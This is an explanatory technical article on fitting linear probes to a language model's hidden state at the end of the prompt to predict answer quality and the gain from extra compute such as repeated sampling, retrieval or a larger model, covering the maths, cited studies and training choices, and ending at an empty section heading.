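# Predicting how much a language model's output will improve from its hidden state at the end of the prompt

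## The hidden state at the end of the prompt and why it is cheap to read

A language model processes the whole prompt before it starts writing its answer one token at a time. By the end of that first pass, it has computed a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, at the last position of the prompt. Researchers have found that a very small statistical model fitted to those numbers can often predict whether the answer will be right. A harder task is to predict how much the answer would improve with more help, such as several attempts instead of one, retrieved documents, longer reasoning, or a bigger model. This help costs money, and many prompts don't need it or can't make use of it, so anyone who runs a model at scale would like to know which prompts would benefit before paying for it.

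### Tokens, layers and the last position

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words, punctuation, and control symbols that users don't type. A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, gives each token a vector of numbers and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward step then transforms the combined information at each position. The layer adds the outputs of both steps to the vector it started from. In the notation of *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), without the token index, this is hˡ = hˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + fˡ, where aˡ is the output of the attention step in layer l and fˡ is the output of the feed-forward step. The vector hˡ is the token's hidden state at that layer.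 Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, has 28 layers and hidden states of 2,048 numbers each.

Chat models are nearly always "decoder-only", which means that each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, gives three reasons for reading the hidden state at the last position of the prompt. First, only that position has access to the whole prompt. Second, it is close to the output: the model multiplies the top layer's state there by one matrix to score every token in the vocabulary (about 152,000 in Qwen3-1.7B) as a candidate for the first token of the answer. Third, the model has not yet written anything, so the state can't mix up the question with text the model has already generated. States from after the answer do tend to predict correctness better, as *HARISSA* (2026) reports for medical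 and reasoning questions, but reading them requires generating the answer first.

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) shows how strongly a model's answer can depend on this one vector. Ding and Zhang took 42 yes/no questions that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model got wrong and, at a late layer, replaced the last position's hidden state with the state from a matched question. The model then answered 57% of them correctly.

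### The last token is often not the user's

Before a chat model receives the user's text, software wraps it in a chat template, a fixed pattern of control tokens that marks who is speaking. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that the template usually ends with tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn, and that without them a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. Some models don't use these closing tokens.

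OpenAI (2025) documents the template for its open gpt-oss models with the prompt "What is 2 + 2?". The template follows the question with a marker that ends the message, a marker that starts a new one, and the word "assistant", which is the final prompt token. The first token the model then writes is a marker for the "channel" the text belongs to (private reasoning or public answer). The token at which the probe reads and the token the model predicts from it are therefore both formatting, unrelated to arithmetic. Qwen2.5's template ends in a line break after "assistant", and DeepSeek-R1's ends in a line break after a marker that opens the model's reasoning.

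The closing tokens are the same for every prompt, so any difference between two prompts' hidden states at that position must have come from attention to the earlier text. The top layer there mostly has to produce a formatting token, which weakens Kazei's second reason, but the middle layers can carry information from the earlier text, possibly including the question's difficulty, whether or not it helps predict the next token.

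The best closing token to read has to be found by testing. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) tried every position in the template's ending and kept the one that did best on validation data. In 12 of 19 combinations of model and dataset, this was a token slightly before the last. For a Qwen2.5 mathematics model it was usually four tokens back, which in that template is the marker closing the user's message. All these positions come after the user's text and before the answer, so the argument for reading at the end of the prompt still holds, though "the final token" is sometimes slightly inaccurate.

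### What a linear probe is

A linear probe turns the hidden state h into one number by a weighted sum:

w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

Here d is the length of the hidden state, w is a list of d weights and b is a constant, which Lugoloobi and colleagues leave out. If the target is a yes/no outcome, a squashing function turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Fitting the probe to examples changes only w and b, not the language model. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), the examples are 444 programming tasks, each with a vector of 2,560 numbers per layer and a label recording whether the model's first program passed its tests.

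If a probe this simple predicts well on prompts it was not fitted to, the hidden state contains the information in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. The model may still not use that information. Ding and Zhang asked eight models 80 questions with premises that contradict common sense, such as that smoking prevents lung cancer in a fictional world. A linear probe recovered the answer that the premises supported at least 96.9% of the time in every model, while the models' own yes/no answers were right between 35% and 52.5% of the time. When the researchers pushed the hidden state along the direction that carried this information, the answers hardly changed. This matters less for forecasting, because a probe can predict the output from a feature that doesn't cause it. But the correlation has to hold on new prompts, and it may not if the probe tracks something incidental.

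### Quality and gain

Suppose someone planning a dinner sends a language model three requests: add 17 and 25, seat eight guests so that no pair on a list of feuds sits together, and give the sixteen-digit number on a gift card in the kitchen drawer. The model gets the sum right every time and the seating plan right on one try in three. It never gets the gift card number, because the number is not in the prompt or the model's training data.

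Each answer gets a quality score of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. (For a request with no single right answer, such as a toast for the same dinner, the score might come from a reward model, a network trained on human preferences to grade answers.) If the model gets four attempts instead of one, we can keep a correct answer if there is one, which for a seating plan is easy to check against the list. Expected quality then stays at 1 for the sum and 0 for the gift card, but rises from 0.33 to 1 − (2/3)⁴, or about 0.80, for the seating plan. The gain is the increase in expected quality from the extra attempts, which is 0.47 for the seating plan and zero for the other two.

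All the attempts should go to the plan, even though a perfect predictor of quality would rank the sum first, the plan second and the gift card last. The obvious rule of thumb, spending attempts on the prompts with the lowest predicted quality, would give them all to the gift card.

### What it costs to read

A language model answers a prompt in two stages. The first, called prefill, runs the whole prompt through the model's layers and stores intermediate results for later use. The second generates the answer, with a separate pass through the model for each new token. Prefill already computes the hidden state at the end of the prompt, so obtaining it requires no extra pass through the model.

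How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of an online guide to running large models, gives figures for LLaMA 2-13B, which has 13 billion parameters and hidden states of 5,120 numbers. Generating one token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so about 13 billion multiplications. A linear probe takes 5,120 multiplications, about 2.5 million times fewer, and answers run to hundreds or thousands of tokens. Running a separate probe at each of the 40 layers would take only about 205,000 multiplications.

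When a model generates text, moving its parameters out of memory usually limits speed more than arithmetic does. The probe also needs far less data from memory. For a single request, the hardware has to fetch about 26 gigabytes of parameters per generated token, compared with 10 kilobytes for the probe's weights.

These numbers leave out two kinds of work, either of which can be substantial. The first is labelling the training data, which requires the model to answer each prompt several times and someone to grade the results. Lugoloobi and colleagues drew 50 answers per prompt from the smaller Qwen models but only 5 from the larger gpt-oss model, because more would have taken too much compute. At 50 answers each, a training set of 6,000 problems requires 300,000 answers from one model. The labelling is done only once, but if the probe saves an average of one answer per prompt, it has to be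 used on 300,000 prompts to save as many answers as the labelling required.

The other is reading the prompt with a model that would not otherwise have run. This doesn't happen when a probe decides how many answers to sample from one model, because that model has to read the prompt anyway. When probes choose between several models, each using its own model's hidden state, every candidate has to read the prompt and only one goes on to answer. Lugoloobi and colleagues recalculated their routing costs with this included and judged the addition minimal. That is believable for their setting, where questions are short and each chosen model writes five full solutions. But with 8,000 tokens of retrieved documents and a 50-token reply, reading takes around 160 times as much arithmetic as writing, so a rejected candidate has already done most of the arithmetic needed to answer. Hardware does, however,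 process prompt tokens far more efficiently than output tokens.

A predictor that adds an adapter (a small set of trainable weights) to the model has a similar problem. The adapter changes the hidden states, so the prediction needs a separate pass over the prompt.

### Where the idea comes from

The probe comes from work on images. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a linear classifier to each layer of a frozen image-recognition network. In ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, the probes' error at naming the object in a picture fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the deepest layer they tested. They pointed out that no layer can add information about the picture that the layer before it lacked. The error falls because the network rearranges the information until a weighted sum can extract it. Likewise, a prompt's hidden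 state contains nothing that you couldn't in principle compute from the text and the model's weights, but a probe is attractive because the model has already done that computation.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) trained language models to predict "P(IK)", the probability that "I know" the answer to a question, before proposing an answer. For each trivia question they sampled 30 answers. If 20 were right, they put the question into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They added an extra output to the model, which they trained and read at the final token. They fine-tuned the entire model along with this output, instead of training only a probe. Their results therefore measure what a model can learn to signal at that position, which may be much more than the hidden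 state contains without this fine-tuning.

On unseen questions from the same trivia set, their 52-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.864. AUROC is the probability that a predictor ranks a random success above a random failure, and 0.5 is chance. With no further training, the same predictor scored 0.928 on arithmetic but only 0.624 on school mathematics problems and 0.606 on guessing the last word of a passage. Training on three more kinds of task, including word guessing, raised the word-guessing score to 0.853.

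Kadavath and colleagues also raised a worry that has persisted since, that the predictor might be learning how hard a question is in general and nothing about this model in particular. They compared two models of similar ability with different training data and found that each was better at predicting its own successes than the other's, but only modestly. They also found that P(IK) rose when the prompt included a document relevant to the question. The difference between the scores with and without the document is already a crude estimate of the gain from retrieval, though they were studying honesty, not how to save computation.

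*Learning How Hard to Think* (Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) trains a predictor of the gain itself. Its motivating example compares three programming tasks, which are testing whether a number is even, balancing a binary tree, and finding a fast exact algorithm for set cover, which probably doesn't exist. Given a prompt, the predictor estimates the marginal gains, meaning the expected improvement from the first sample, the second, the third and so on. Damani and colleagues built one version as a small two-layer network on the last hidden state and another as an adapter on the language model, so neither is a linear probe. The success of such lightweight predictors suggested to them that models may learn to represent difficulty during ordinary training. The small network is better evidence for this, because the adapter changes the hidden states.

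## What the probe is asked to predict: quality, success rate or gain

The gain in the dinner example came from four attempts instead of one, but the same definition works for any two procedures. Write q_A(x) for the expected quality of the answer to prompt x under procedure A. When a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, this is the success rate, the probability that a single run gets the prompt right. If B is a costlier procedure, the gain from using B is

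gain(x) = q_B(x) − q_A(x)

The marginal gain is this difference when B uses just one more unit of computation than A, for example eight samples instead of seven.

Many probes, including those of Lugoloobi and colleagues, predict the success rate rather than the gain. Giving the most help where predicted quality is lowest failed for the gift card, and it can fail outside language models too. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023) reports a field experiment on reminding students to renew their financial aid. Reminding only the half of students least likely to renew would have raised renewals from 36.5% to about 38.5%. That is less than a third of the gain from reminding everyone, so reminding a random half would have done better.

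A gain can also be negative. Ogunade (2026), in *Structure, Association, and Decision Value*, compared how well a small and a medium-sized model judge whether one sentence follows from another in 15 African languages. Switching to the medium-sized model corrected the answer on 24.7% of examples but made a correct answer wrong on 11.2%.

### Several samples and a perfect checker

The relation between success rate and gain is simplest when we draw several answers and have a perfect verifier, meaning a check that always recognises a right answer. Let λ be the success rate of one sample. If the samples are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1−λ)^k, so best-of-k succeeds with probability

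1 − (1−λ)^k

The b-th sample helps only if the first b−1 failed and this one is right, so its expected gain is λ(1−λ)^(b−1). Damani and colleagues print the exponent as b, but their definition of marginal reward, q(x, b) − q(x, b−1), gives b−1. The difference is largest for the first sample. On a prompt with λ = 0.9, the printed exponent would give that sample a gain of 0.09 instead of 0.9. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) uses the same expression with exponent k for the step from k samples to k+1, which agrees with b−1.

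| Success rate λ | Best of 1 | Best of 8 | Gain from 1 to 8 | Added by the 8th sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.017 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.033 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.004 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.000 |

The gain from 1 to 8 samples is (1−λ) − (1−λ)^8. Setting its derivative to zero gives 1−λ = 8^(−1/7), or about 0.743, so the gain is largest near λ = 0.26. With more samples, the peak moves towards harder prompts, and for the gain from 1 to 64 samples it is near λ = 0.06. Bae (2026) points out in *Give Up to Get More* that the b-th sample on its own adds the most at λ = 1/b.

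Bae also found that at least 13 of 221 papers on allocating a language model's computation give the most attempts to the hardest prompts, with no exception for hopeless ones. This is close to optimal when the model solves most of the prompts and the budget is large. On sets of problems that the model mostly fails, the best such rule captured at most 13% of the achievable improvement over an equal split, even though Bae supplied it with the true success rates, as a perfect probe for λ would.

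Something similar happens when the extra money buys a stronger system. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) took 300 software-repair tasks and measured each task's difficulty as the share of 16 public systems that failed it. Harder tasks tended to gain less from moving to the premium systems (rank correlation −0.78), because those systems also failed many of the hardest tasks. Part of this correlation is probably arithmetic, since a task's measured difficulty is lower when premium systems solve it. But the correlation stayed negative when He and colleagues left out the tasks that no system solved.

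Averages over a set of prompts can mislead in the same way. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) compares two imaginary sets of three problems, one with success rates of 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9 and the other with 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. The average success rate is 53% in the first set and 13% in the second. But with 100 samples per problem, the expected share of problems solved at least once is about 70% in the first set and nearly 100% in the second, because all 100 samples will usually fail on the problem with a success rate of 0.001.

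The gain depends on the verifier. If we can't tell right answers from wrong ones and pick one of the eight at random, the success rate is still λ and the gain is zero for every prompt.

### When the current success rate leaves the gain open

With a perfect verifier, the success rate determines the gain from more samples, although this gain rises and then falls as the success rate increases. The success rate doesn't determine the gain from most other kinds of help. Extra attempts never help with the gift card number, for example, but searching the owner's email for the receipt might raise the success rate from 0 to 1. The same search gains nothing for a number that appears in no document, even though the two prompts have equal quality without retrieval.

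Treating each extra block of reasoning tokens as one more attempt in the formula can give wrong predictions, even though longer reasoning looks more like repeated sampling. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) explains that an unfinished attempt may already contain a workable strategy and need more tokens only to carry it out. For example, if a straightforward proof takes three blocks to write, the success rate after one block is zero. The formula then predicts zero for any number of blocks, but the model may finish the proof every time it has three.

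Graded scores have the same problem even under plain best-of-k. Suppose a reward model's scores for a prompt follow a bell curve. The best of eight samples then lies on average about 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. If two prompts both average 5 points but one has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the other of 2, their gains are about 0.14 and 2.8 points. The gain here depends only on the standard deviation, but a quality probe predicts the mean. Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Overhead Introspection for Adaptive Test-Time Compute*, therefore train a model to predict the whole distribution of rewards for its answers. This training changes the model's own weights, so the predictor is not a plain probe.

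### The error from averaging first

Even where the formula holds, applying it to a predicted success rate can give badly wrong gains. Suppose the hidden state doesn't let the probe distinguish two equally likely kinds of prompt, one with λ = 0 and the other with λ = 0.5. The best single prediction of λ is the mean, 0.25, which the formula turns into a gain of 0.65, about the highest possible. But the true gains are 0 and 0.50, so the average is about 0.25. An allocator using the formula would rank these prompts above one whose λ is known to be 0.5, even though that prompt gains about twice as much on average.

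Using the mean λ to calculate the total gain from 1 to k samples never underestimates the average gain, because the gain is a concave function of λ (Jensen's inequality). But it can underestimate the gain from a single late sample. If λ is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, using the mean of 0.5 gives a gain of 0.004 from the eighth sample. The true average is 0.024, six times as much, and nearly all of it comes from the prompts where λ is 0.1.

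Sha, Zhai and Zhao (2026) faced this problem in *ThinkPrior* when choosing prompts for reinforcement learning. Their training method draws a group of answers to each prompt and learns from the differences between their scores, so it learns nothing from a group that is all correct or all wrong. With eight answers and λ = 0.5, the chance of a mixed group is 0.992. But an estimate of 0.5 could also mean that the model either always solves the prompt or always fails it, and we don't yet know which. The chance of a mixed group is then zero. Sha and colleagues therefore give each prompt a probability distribution over success rates and average the chance of a mixed group over it. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) does much the same for a whole benchmark. It fits a distribution of success rates across problems and averages 1 − (1−λ)^k over that distribution.

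Errors in the predicted success rate are especially harmful near zero. Damani and colleagues warn that a prompt with a true success rate of 0% can look worth a large budget if the prediction is 1%. Under the formula, the eighth sample adds 0.009 at λ = 0.01, over twice what it adds at λ = 0.5. Rounding down to zero is no safer. *Where to Spend Rollouts* (2026) considers prompts on which the first few samples all failed. An estimate of exactly zero gives every further sample a value of zero, so a prompt with a true λ of 0.02 would never get another attempt while any other prompt had something to gain.

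### When to train on the gain itself

The direct solution is to label each training prompt with its measured gain and fit the probe to those labels. An ordinary least-squares fit estimates the average label among prompts that look alike, which in the example above is the correct 0.25 rather than 0.65. We can measure the gain for a single prompt by running both procedures on it as many times as our compute allows, which is impossible with a single student, who either gets a reminder or doesn't.

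The main argument against predicting gain is the number of runs needed to measure it. Suppose a procedure that uses little compute succeeds half the time, one that uses more succeeds 60% of the time, and we run each 10 times. The measured gain has a standard error of 0.22, more than twice the true gain of 0.10. With 50 runs of each, the standard error is still 0.10. Quality labels are less noisy, and quality usually varies more from prompt to prompt, so the same amount of noise distorts a ranking of prompts less. *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021) makes this argument for advertising and similar problems, where predicting the outcome can work better than predicting the effect if effects are small and outcomes are informative about them.

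For repeated sampling, one set of answers is enough to estimate the success rate at several budgets. But if 1 of 10 answers is right, putting p = 0.1 into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^8 gives a best-of-8 success rate of 0.57, and labels made this way are too low on average. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* uses the standard unbiased estimate, which is the chance that 8 of those 10 answers, picked at random, include a right one (0.80 in this example).

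A compromise is to keep the quality predictor but measure the average gain at each level of predicted quality. *When Do Experiments Improve Treatment Prioritization?* (Fernández-Loría, Hou and Loría, 2022) studies this approach for customers and patients. For a probe, we could sort held-out prompts into bins by predicted success rate and run both procedures on each bin. In the example, we would measure a gain of 0.25 for the bin at 0.25, which removes the averaging error. This takes far less data than predicting gains prompt by prompt, since there is only one curve to learn, but it can't separate prompts that have the same predicted quality and different gains.

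Whether separating them is worthwhile depends on how much help is available. In an advertising experiment with 14 million users, Fernández-Loría and colleagues compared this compromise with estimating each user's effect individually. Individual estimates from a million treated users nearly tripled the campaign's value when they could advertise to only the top 1% of users, but brought no detectable improvement when they could advertise to half, even with 8.3 million treated users.

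For extra samples with a reliable verifier, a success-rate probe with measured gains in each bin is a sensible default, because the gain depends only on the success rate λ. I expect training directly on the gain to help mainly with retrieval, longer reasoning, a different model, or best-of-k with graded scores, where prompts of equal quality can have very different gains. But predicting the gain directly may not work. He et al. tried asking a model to forecast it and fitting probes to embeddings of the task description, and neither method was reliable.

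The measure of gain used for the training labels also matters. Ogunade first trained a router, which picks a model for each example, on the change in the probability that the models gave to the correct answer, but scored it on the change in correctness. These two measures have a correlation of only 0.655, and different signals predict them. The small model's confidence was the best single predictor of the change in correctness but had essentially no relation to the change in probability. Changing only the training labels, so that the same router learned from correctness, raised its accuracy slightly, from 52.4% to 53.5%, when it could send 60% of examples to the larger model.

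### Gains as ratios

Some researchers define the gain as a ratio. For retrieval, Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026), in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, use

log[(q_B + ε) / (q_A + ε)]

where q_B is the quality of the answer with retrieved passages, q_A is the quality without them, and ε is 10⁻¹², there to prevent division by zero. If retrieval raises the quality from 0.45 to 0.9, the log-ratio gain is log 2, or 0.69. If it raises the quality from 0.001 to 0.9, the log-ratio gain is log 900, or 6.8. The improvement in quality is twice as large in the second case, but the log-ratio is ten times as large. From exactly zero to 0.9 it would be 27.5, a number that depends mostly on the choice of ε.

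Worse, going from 0.001 to 0.01, where both answers are useless, counts as 2.3, over three times as much as going from 0.45 to 0.9. Such extreme values have the most influence on a probe fitted by squared error. Dado and colleagues found that most of their gains were close to zero, with heavy tails, especially the positive one. They rescaled the gains to a common mean and spread before training their internal predictor. This keeps one quality measure from dominating the others, but the outliers remain just as extreme relative to the other gains.

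If we only want to know whether retrieval helps on a given prompt, a perfect predictor of either the log-ratio or the difference would do, because the two always have the same sign. But when the outcome is uncertain, their averages can have opposite signs. Say retrieval is equally likely to raise quality from 0.001 to 0.01 or to lower it from 0.9 to 0.45. The average log-ratio is +0.8, which favours retrieval, while the average change in quality is −0.22. Unlike log-ratios, differences also add up across prompts to the total change in quality. A ratio makes sense when doubling quality is worth the same at any starting level, which is rarely true of answers to questions.

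### Reward scores with an arbitrary offset

When the quality score comes from a reward model, predicting a gain has an advantage over predicting quality. Developers usually train reward models on pairs of answers to the same prompt, using the Bradley–Terry model. It sets the probability that people prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ at

σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where r is the reward score and σ is a squashing function like the one in a yes/no probe. Only the difference between two scores enters. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, adding the same constant to every score for a prompt changes none of these probabilities, so the training data can't determine that constant, and it may differ from one prompt to the next.

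Suppose that a toast for the dinner scores 2 from a small model and 3 from a large one, and an invitation scores −1 and 0. Adding 5 to both invitation scores would fit the training data equally well and put the invitations above the toasts, so the scores don't show which are better. The gain from the large model is 1 point for both requests either way, because the offset cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The offset doesn't cancel in a ratio, which is another reason, besides negative values, to avoid the log-ratio with these scores.

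In practice, the offset is less erratic than it could be. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) used linear models to predict the average reward of 32 sampled answers from a separate text model's embedding of the prompt. On unseen prompts, the predictions explained 46% to 59% of the variance with one reward model and 22% to 44% with another, depending on which language model wrote the answers. This doesn't show that reward levels are comparable across prompts, since a reward model that scored all coding answers 3 points too high would have an offset that was easy to predict from the text. The predictions also helped choose between language models for the same prompt, which is better evidence because any shared offset cancels out.

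Reward-model developers could remove most of the ambiguity by having people compare answers to different prompts, because a separate offset for each prompt would then change the predicted preferences. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) recommends such comparisons for a different reason, that they can make the preference data more informative.

To choose between a weak and a strong model, Damani and colleagues predict the average of σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where y₁ comes from the strong model and y₂ from the weak one. This avoids the offset, but it gives the probability that the strong model's answer is preferable, which is not quite the same as the gain. An answer that is 3 points better gets 0.95 and one that is 6 points better gets 0.998, so the target hardly distinguishes the two. In their experiments, however, they score the choices by average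 reward, where the 6-point gain counts twice as much.

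## How the probe is trained

To train a probe to predict the gain, researchers start with a few hundred to tens of thousands of prompts and set some aside for the final test. They run the language model once on each prompt and save its hidden states at the last few prompt tokens, often at every layer. They then sample K answers to each prompt with the procedure that uses less compute and K with the one that uses more, score all the answers, and average the scores for each procedure. The difference between the two averages is the prompt's label. They fit a probe at each layer and token position, keep the one that predicts best on prompts outside its training data, and run it once on the test prompts.

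A quality probe needs only one set of answers per prompt. For the MATH dataset of competition problems, Lugoloobi and colleagues used 6,000 problems to fit probes, 1,500 to choose between them, and 5,000 for testing.

Nearly all the computing goes into running the language model. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used about 160 GPU-hours for six models, while fitting a probe to 10,000 stored hidden states took under three minutes on an ordinary processor. They chose datasets on which the models answer a moderate share of questions correctly, so that there are plenty of both right and wrong answers. They also avoided multiple-choice questions, which a model can get right by guessing.

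Scoring errors can do more damage than a poor choice of probe. Damani and colleagues found that their automatic math checker marked 25/2 wrong when the reference answer was 12.5, and "x=2" wrong when the reference was 2. A probe trained on such labels partly learns which problems have answers in awkward formats. Damani and colleagues then had another language model recheck every answer the checker had rejected, which made training more stable.

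All answers to a prompt must be on the same side of the split between training and test data. Otherwise the probe can do well on the test data by matching hidden states it was trained on. Any preprocessing must also avoid using information from the test prompts, so Kazei rescales the entries of the hidden state using averages and spreads from the training prompts alone.

### Why squared error gives the average gain

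Let h be the hidden state, y the measured gain and f(h) the probe's prediction. Write m(h) for the average of y among prompts with hidden state h. For any f,

E[(y − f(h))²] = E[(y − m(h))²] + E[(m(h) − f(h))²]

The cross term disappears because y − m(h) averages to zero at every h. The first term on the right doesn't depend on the probe, so the best possible probe predicts m(h), which makes the second term zero. Sampling noise in the labels also averages to zero, so m(h) is the average true gain as well as the average measured gain.

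Suppose the probe can't distinguish between three prompts with gains of 0, 0 and 0.6. Minimising squared error gives a prediction of 0.2 for each, which is the mean. Minimising absolute error gives the median, 0, and an allocator would then allocate nothing to any of them. This difference matters because many gains are close to zero and a few are large.

The probe predicts an average outcome, which a particular run may not match. *How Much is Left?* (2026) makes this point about a probe that predicts answer length. Length varies between samples from the same prompt, and a probe trained with squared error can only estimate the average.

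Two prompts almost never have the same hidden state, and a linear probe can't represent every function m(h). Training finds the weighted sum closest to m(h) in squared error, which can be a poor match. For example, with repeated sampling and a perfect verifier, the gain rises and then falls as the success rate increases. If the hidden state encodes the success rate along a single direction, a weighted sum along that direction can't follow this pattern. A linear probe can instead predict the success rate, and a curve from success rate to measured gain can then capture the rise and fall.

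### Ridge regression

With thousands of entries in the hidden state, plain least squares usually fails. Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights and minimises

Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)² + α‖w‖²

where i runs over the training prompts, ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and α sets the strength of the penalty. Put the hidden states in a matrix H, one row per prompt, and subtract the average from each column of H and from the labels y. The solution is

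w = (HᵀH + αI)⁻¹ Hᵀy

where I is the identity matrix. The constant b then makes the average prediction equal the average label.

The programming dataset from earlier has 444 tasks and hidden states of 2,560 numbers, so HᵀH is a 2,560 × 2,560 matrix of rank at most 443 and has no inverse without the penalty. In general, infinitely many sets of weights then fit every training label exactly, including its noise. Adding a vector at right angles to all the training states to w leaves every training prediction the same, but predictions for new prompts will change. Adding αI to HᵀH makes it invertible and leaves one solution.

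The penalty also shrinks weights most along directions in which the training states vary little, where the data provide little evidence about the weight. If the states have a total squared spread of s² along a direction, ridge keeps a fraction s²/(s² + α) of the unpenalised weight. With α = 10, it keeps 99% of the weight when s² is 1,000 and 9% when s² is 1. This is why a penalty usually helps even when there are more prompts than dimensions.

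Lugoloobi and colleagues tried eight values of α from 0.001 to 10,000 and chose between them on validation data. Hasanaliyev and colleagues, whose linear models take a separate text embedding as input, set α to 1 "to optimize R² performance", but they split their data into only a training half and a test half, with no validation set. If they compared values on the test half, their results are too good, but only slightly, because they chose a single value for all models.

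Some researchers cut the number of dimensions before fitting the probe. Principal component analysis replaces the entries of the hidden state with the combinations of them that vary most across the training states. Kazei keeps 16 of these combinations in place of 2,048 entries, and finds that its results hold with 4 to 64. If information about the gain lies in a direction with little variation, this method deletes it, whereas ridge only shrinks it.

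Some probes use every layer, which avoids having to choose one. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) joins the states from all layers into one vector, which has 59,392 numbers for Qwen3-1.7B and 663,552 for Llama-3.3-70B. Running the probe still takes less than a millisecond, but with hundreds of weights for every training prompt, it relies heavily on the regularization penalty to avoid overfitting.

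### Losses for success rates

When the label is a success rate λ between 0 and 1, a common alternative to squared error is cross-entropy,

−λ log λ̂ − (1 − λ) log(1 − λ̂)

where λ̂ is the predicted rate, which the probe gets by passing its weighted sum through the squashing function. Damani and colleagues use this for mathematics and code, though they print it without the minus signs. Cross-entropy has its minimum at the average λ among prompts that look alike, so in principle it estimates the same quantity as squared error.

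The two losses weight mistakes differently. Squared error penalizes predicting 0.01 when the truth is 0.10 as much as predicting 0.50 when the truth is 0.59. Cross-entropy penalizes the first mistake about nine times as much as the second, measured by how far the loss exceeds its minimum. This suits repeated sampling, where confusing a nearly hopeless prompt with a difficult one can waste many samples. But cross-entropy can't use negative gains or raw reward scores as labels, so those usually require squared error.

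Cross-entropy on a fraction is the same as logistic regression on the individual answers, so it gives the same fit as training on the repeated "I know" and "I don't know" labels that Kadavath and colleagues used.

When each prompt has only one answer, the label is a single pass or fail, and the probe is trained by ordinary logistic regression. If that answer is sampled randomly, the probe still estimates the success rate, but from noisier labels. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues set the sampling temperature to zero, which makes the model pick its most likely token at every step. Their probe therefore predicts whether that one answer is right, which is less useful for predicting how much further samples would help. Labels such as "the majority of five answers is right" change the target again, since a prompt with three right answers gets the same label as one with five.

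The simplest method has no loss function. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues average the hidden states of the questions the model got right (μ_true) and of those it got wrong (μ_false), and take the difference as their direction:

w = μ_true − μ_false

score(h) = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖

Here μ is the midpoint between the two averages. The score can be any number, so it ranks questions but is not a probability. With pass or fail labels, ridge regression approaches this same direction as its penalty grows without limit. The direction is therefore very stable, and the researchers needed only 2,560 questions to match the performance they got from 48,540. However, the method ignores correlations between the entries of the hidden state, so if two entries carry the same information, it counts that information twice.

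A simpler direction may lose less accuracy when the data change. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) compared a linear direction with a trained linear classifier at recognising unanswerable questions, using 12 pairings of different training and test datasets. With a recalibrated threshold, the direction was significantly more accurate in 11 pairings for one model and 10 for another. With the original threshold, it was ahead in only 7 for each model, so much of the advantage depends on having some labelled data from the new source.

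### One head or two

A probe can predict the gain with a single output, or "head". Alternatively, we can predict quality under each procedure with a separate head and subtract. For ridge regression with the same prompts, hidden states and α, the two approaches are identical, because the solution is linear in the labels:

w_B − w_A = (HᵀH + αI)⁻¹ Hᵀ(y_B − y_A)

Predicting the gain with a single head and subtracting the predictions of two quality heads give different results when the heads use different penalties or layers, or apply a squashing function to their outputs. In these cases, the single head is usually more accurate because we can tune its penalty for the gain. Gains tend to be smaller and noisier than quality scores, so they need a stronger penalty. Two heads tuned for quality may each be accurate, but the error in their difference can still be larger than the gain.

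Training a separate quality predictor for each model is easier to maintain than training one predictor for each pair. Ten models need only ten quality predictors but form 45 pairs, and adding an eleventh model means training just one more quality predictor. Hasanaliyev and colleagues predicted which of two language models would earn the higher reward on a prompt by subtracting one model's predicted reward from the other's. This was as accurate as a classifier trained directly on comparisons of that pair.

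The heads can also read different inputs. Dado and colleagues give one head the question alone and the other the question with five retrieved passages, each through its own adapter, and combine the two outputs as a log-ratio. They train the whole system on the squared error of the gain. They describe the outputs as predicted quality scores, but doubling both leaves the log-ratio unchanged, so this training can't ensure that either output predicts quality accurately.

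For best-of-k, Damani and colleagues train one predictor with an output for every budget. Its label is the list of marginal gains, and its loss is the sum of squared errors. In their chat experiments, they estimated these gains by resampling from eight scored answers per prompt. If they drew with replacement, as is usual, a simulated best-of-eight includes the best of the eight answers only 66% of the time, so the labels are too low at large budgets.

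### Noise in the labels

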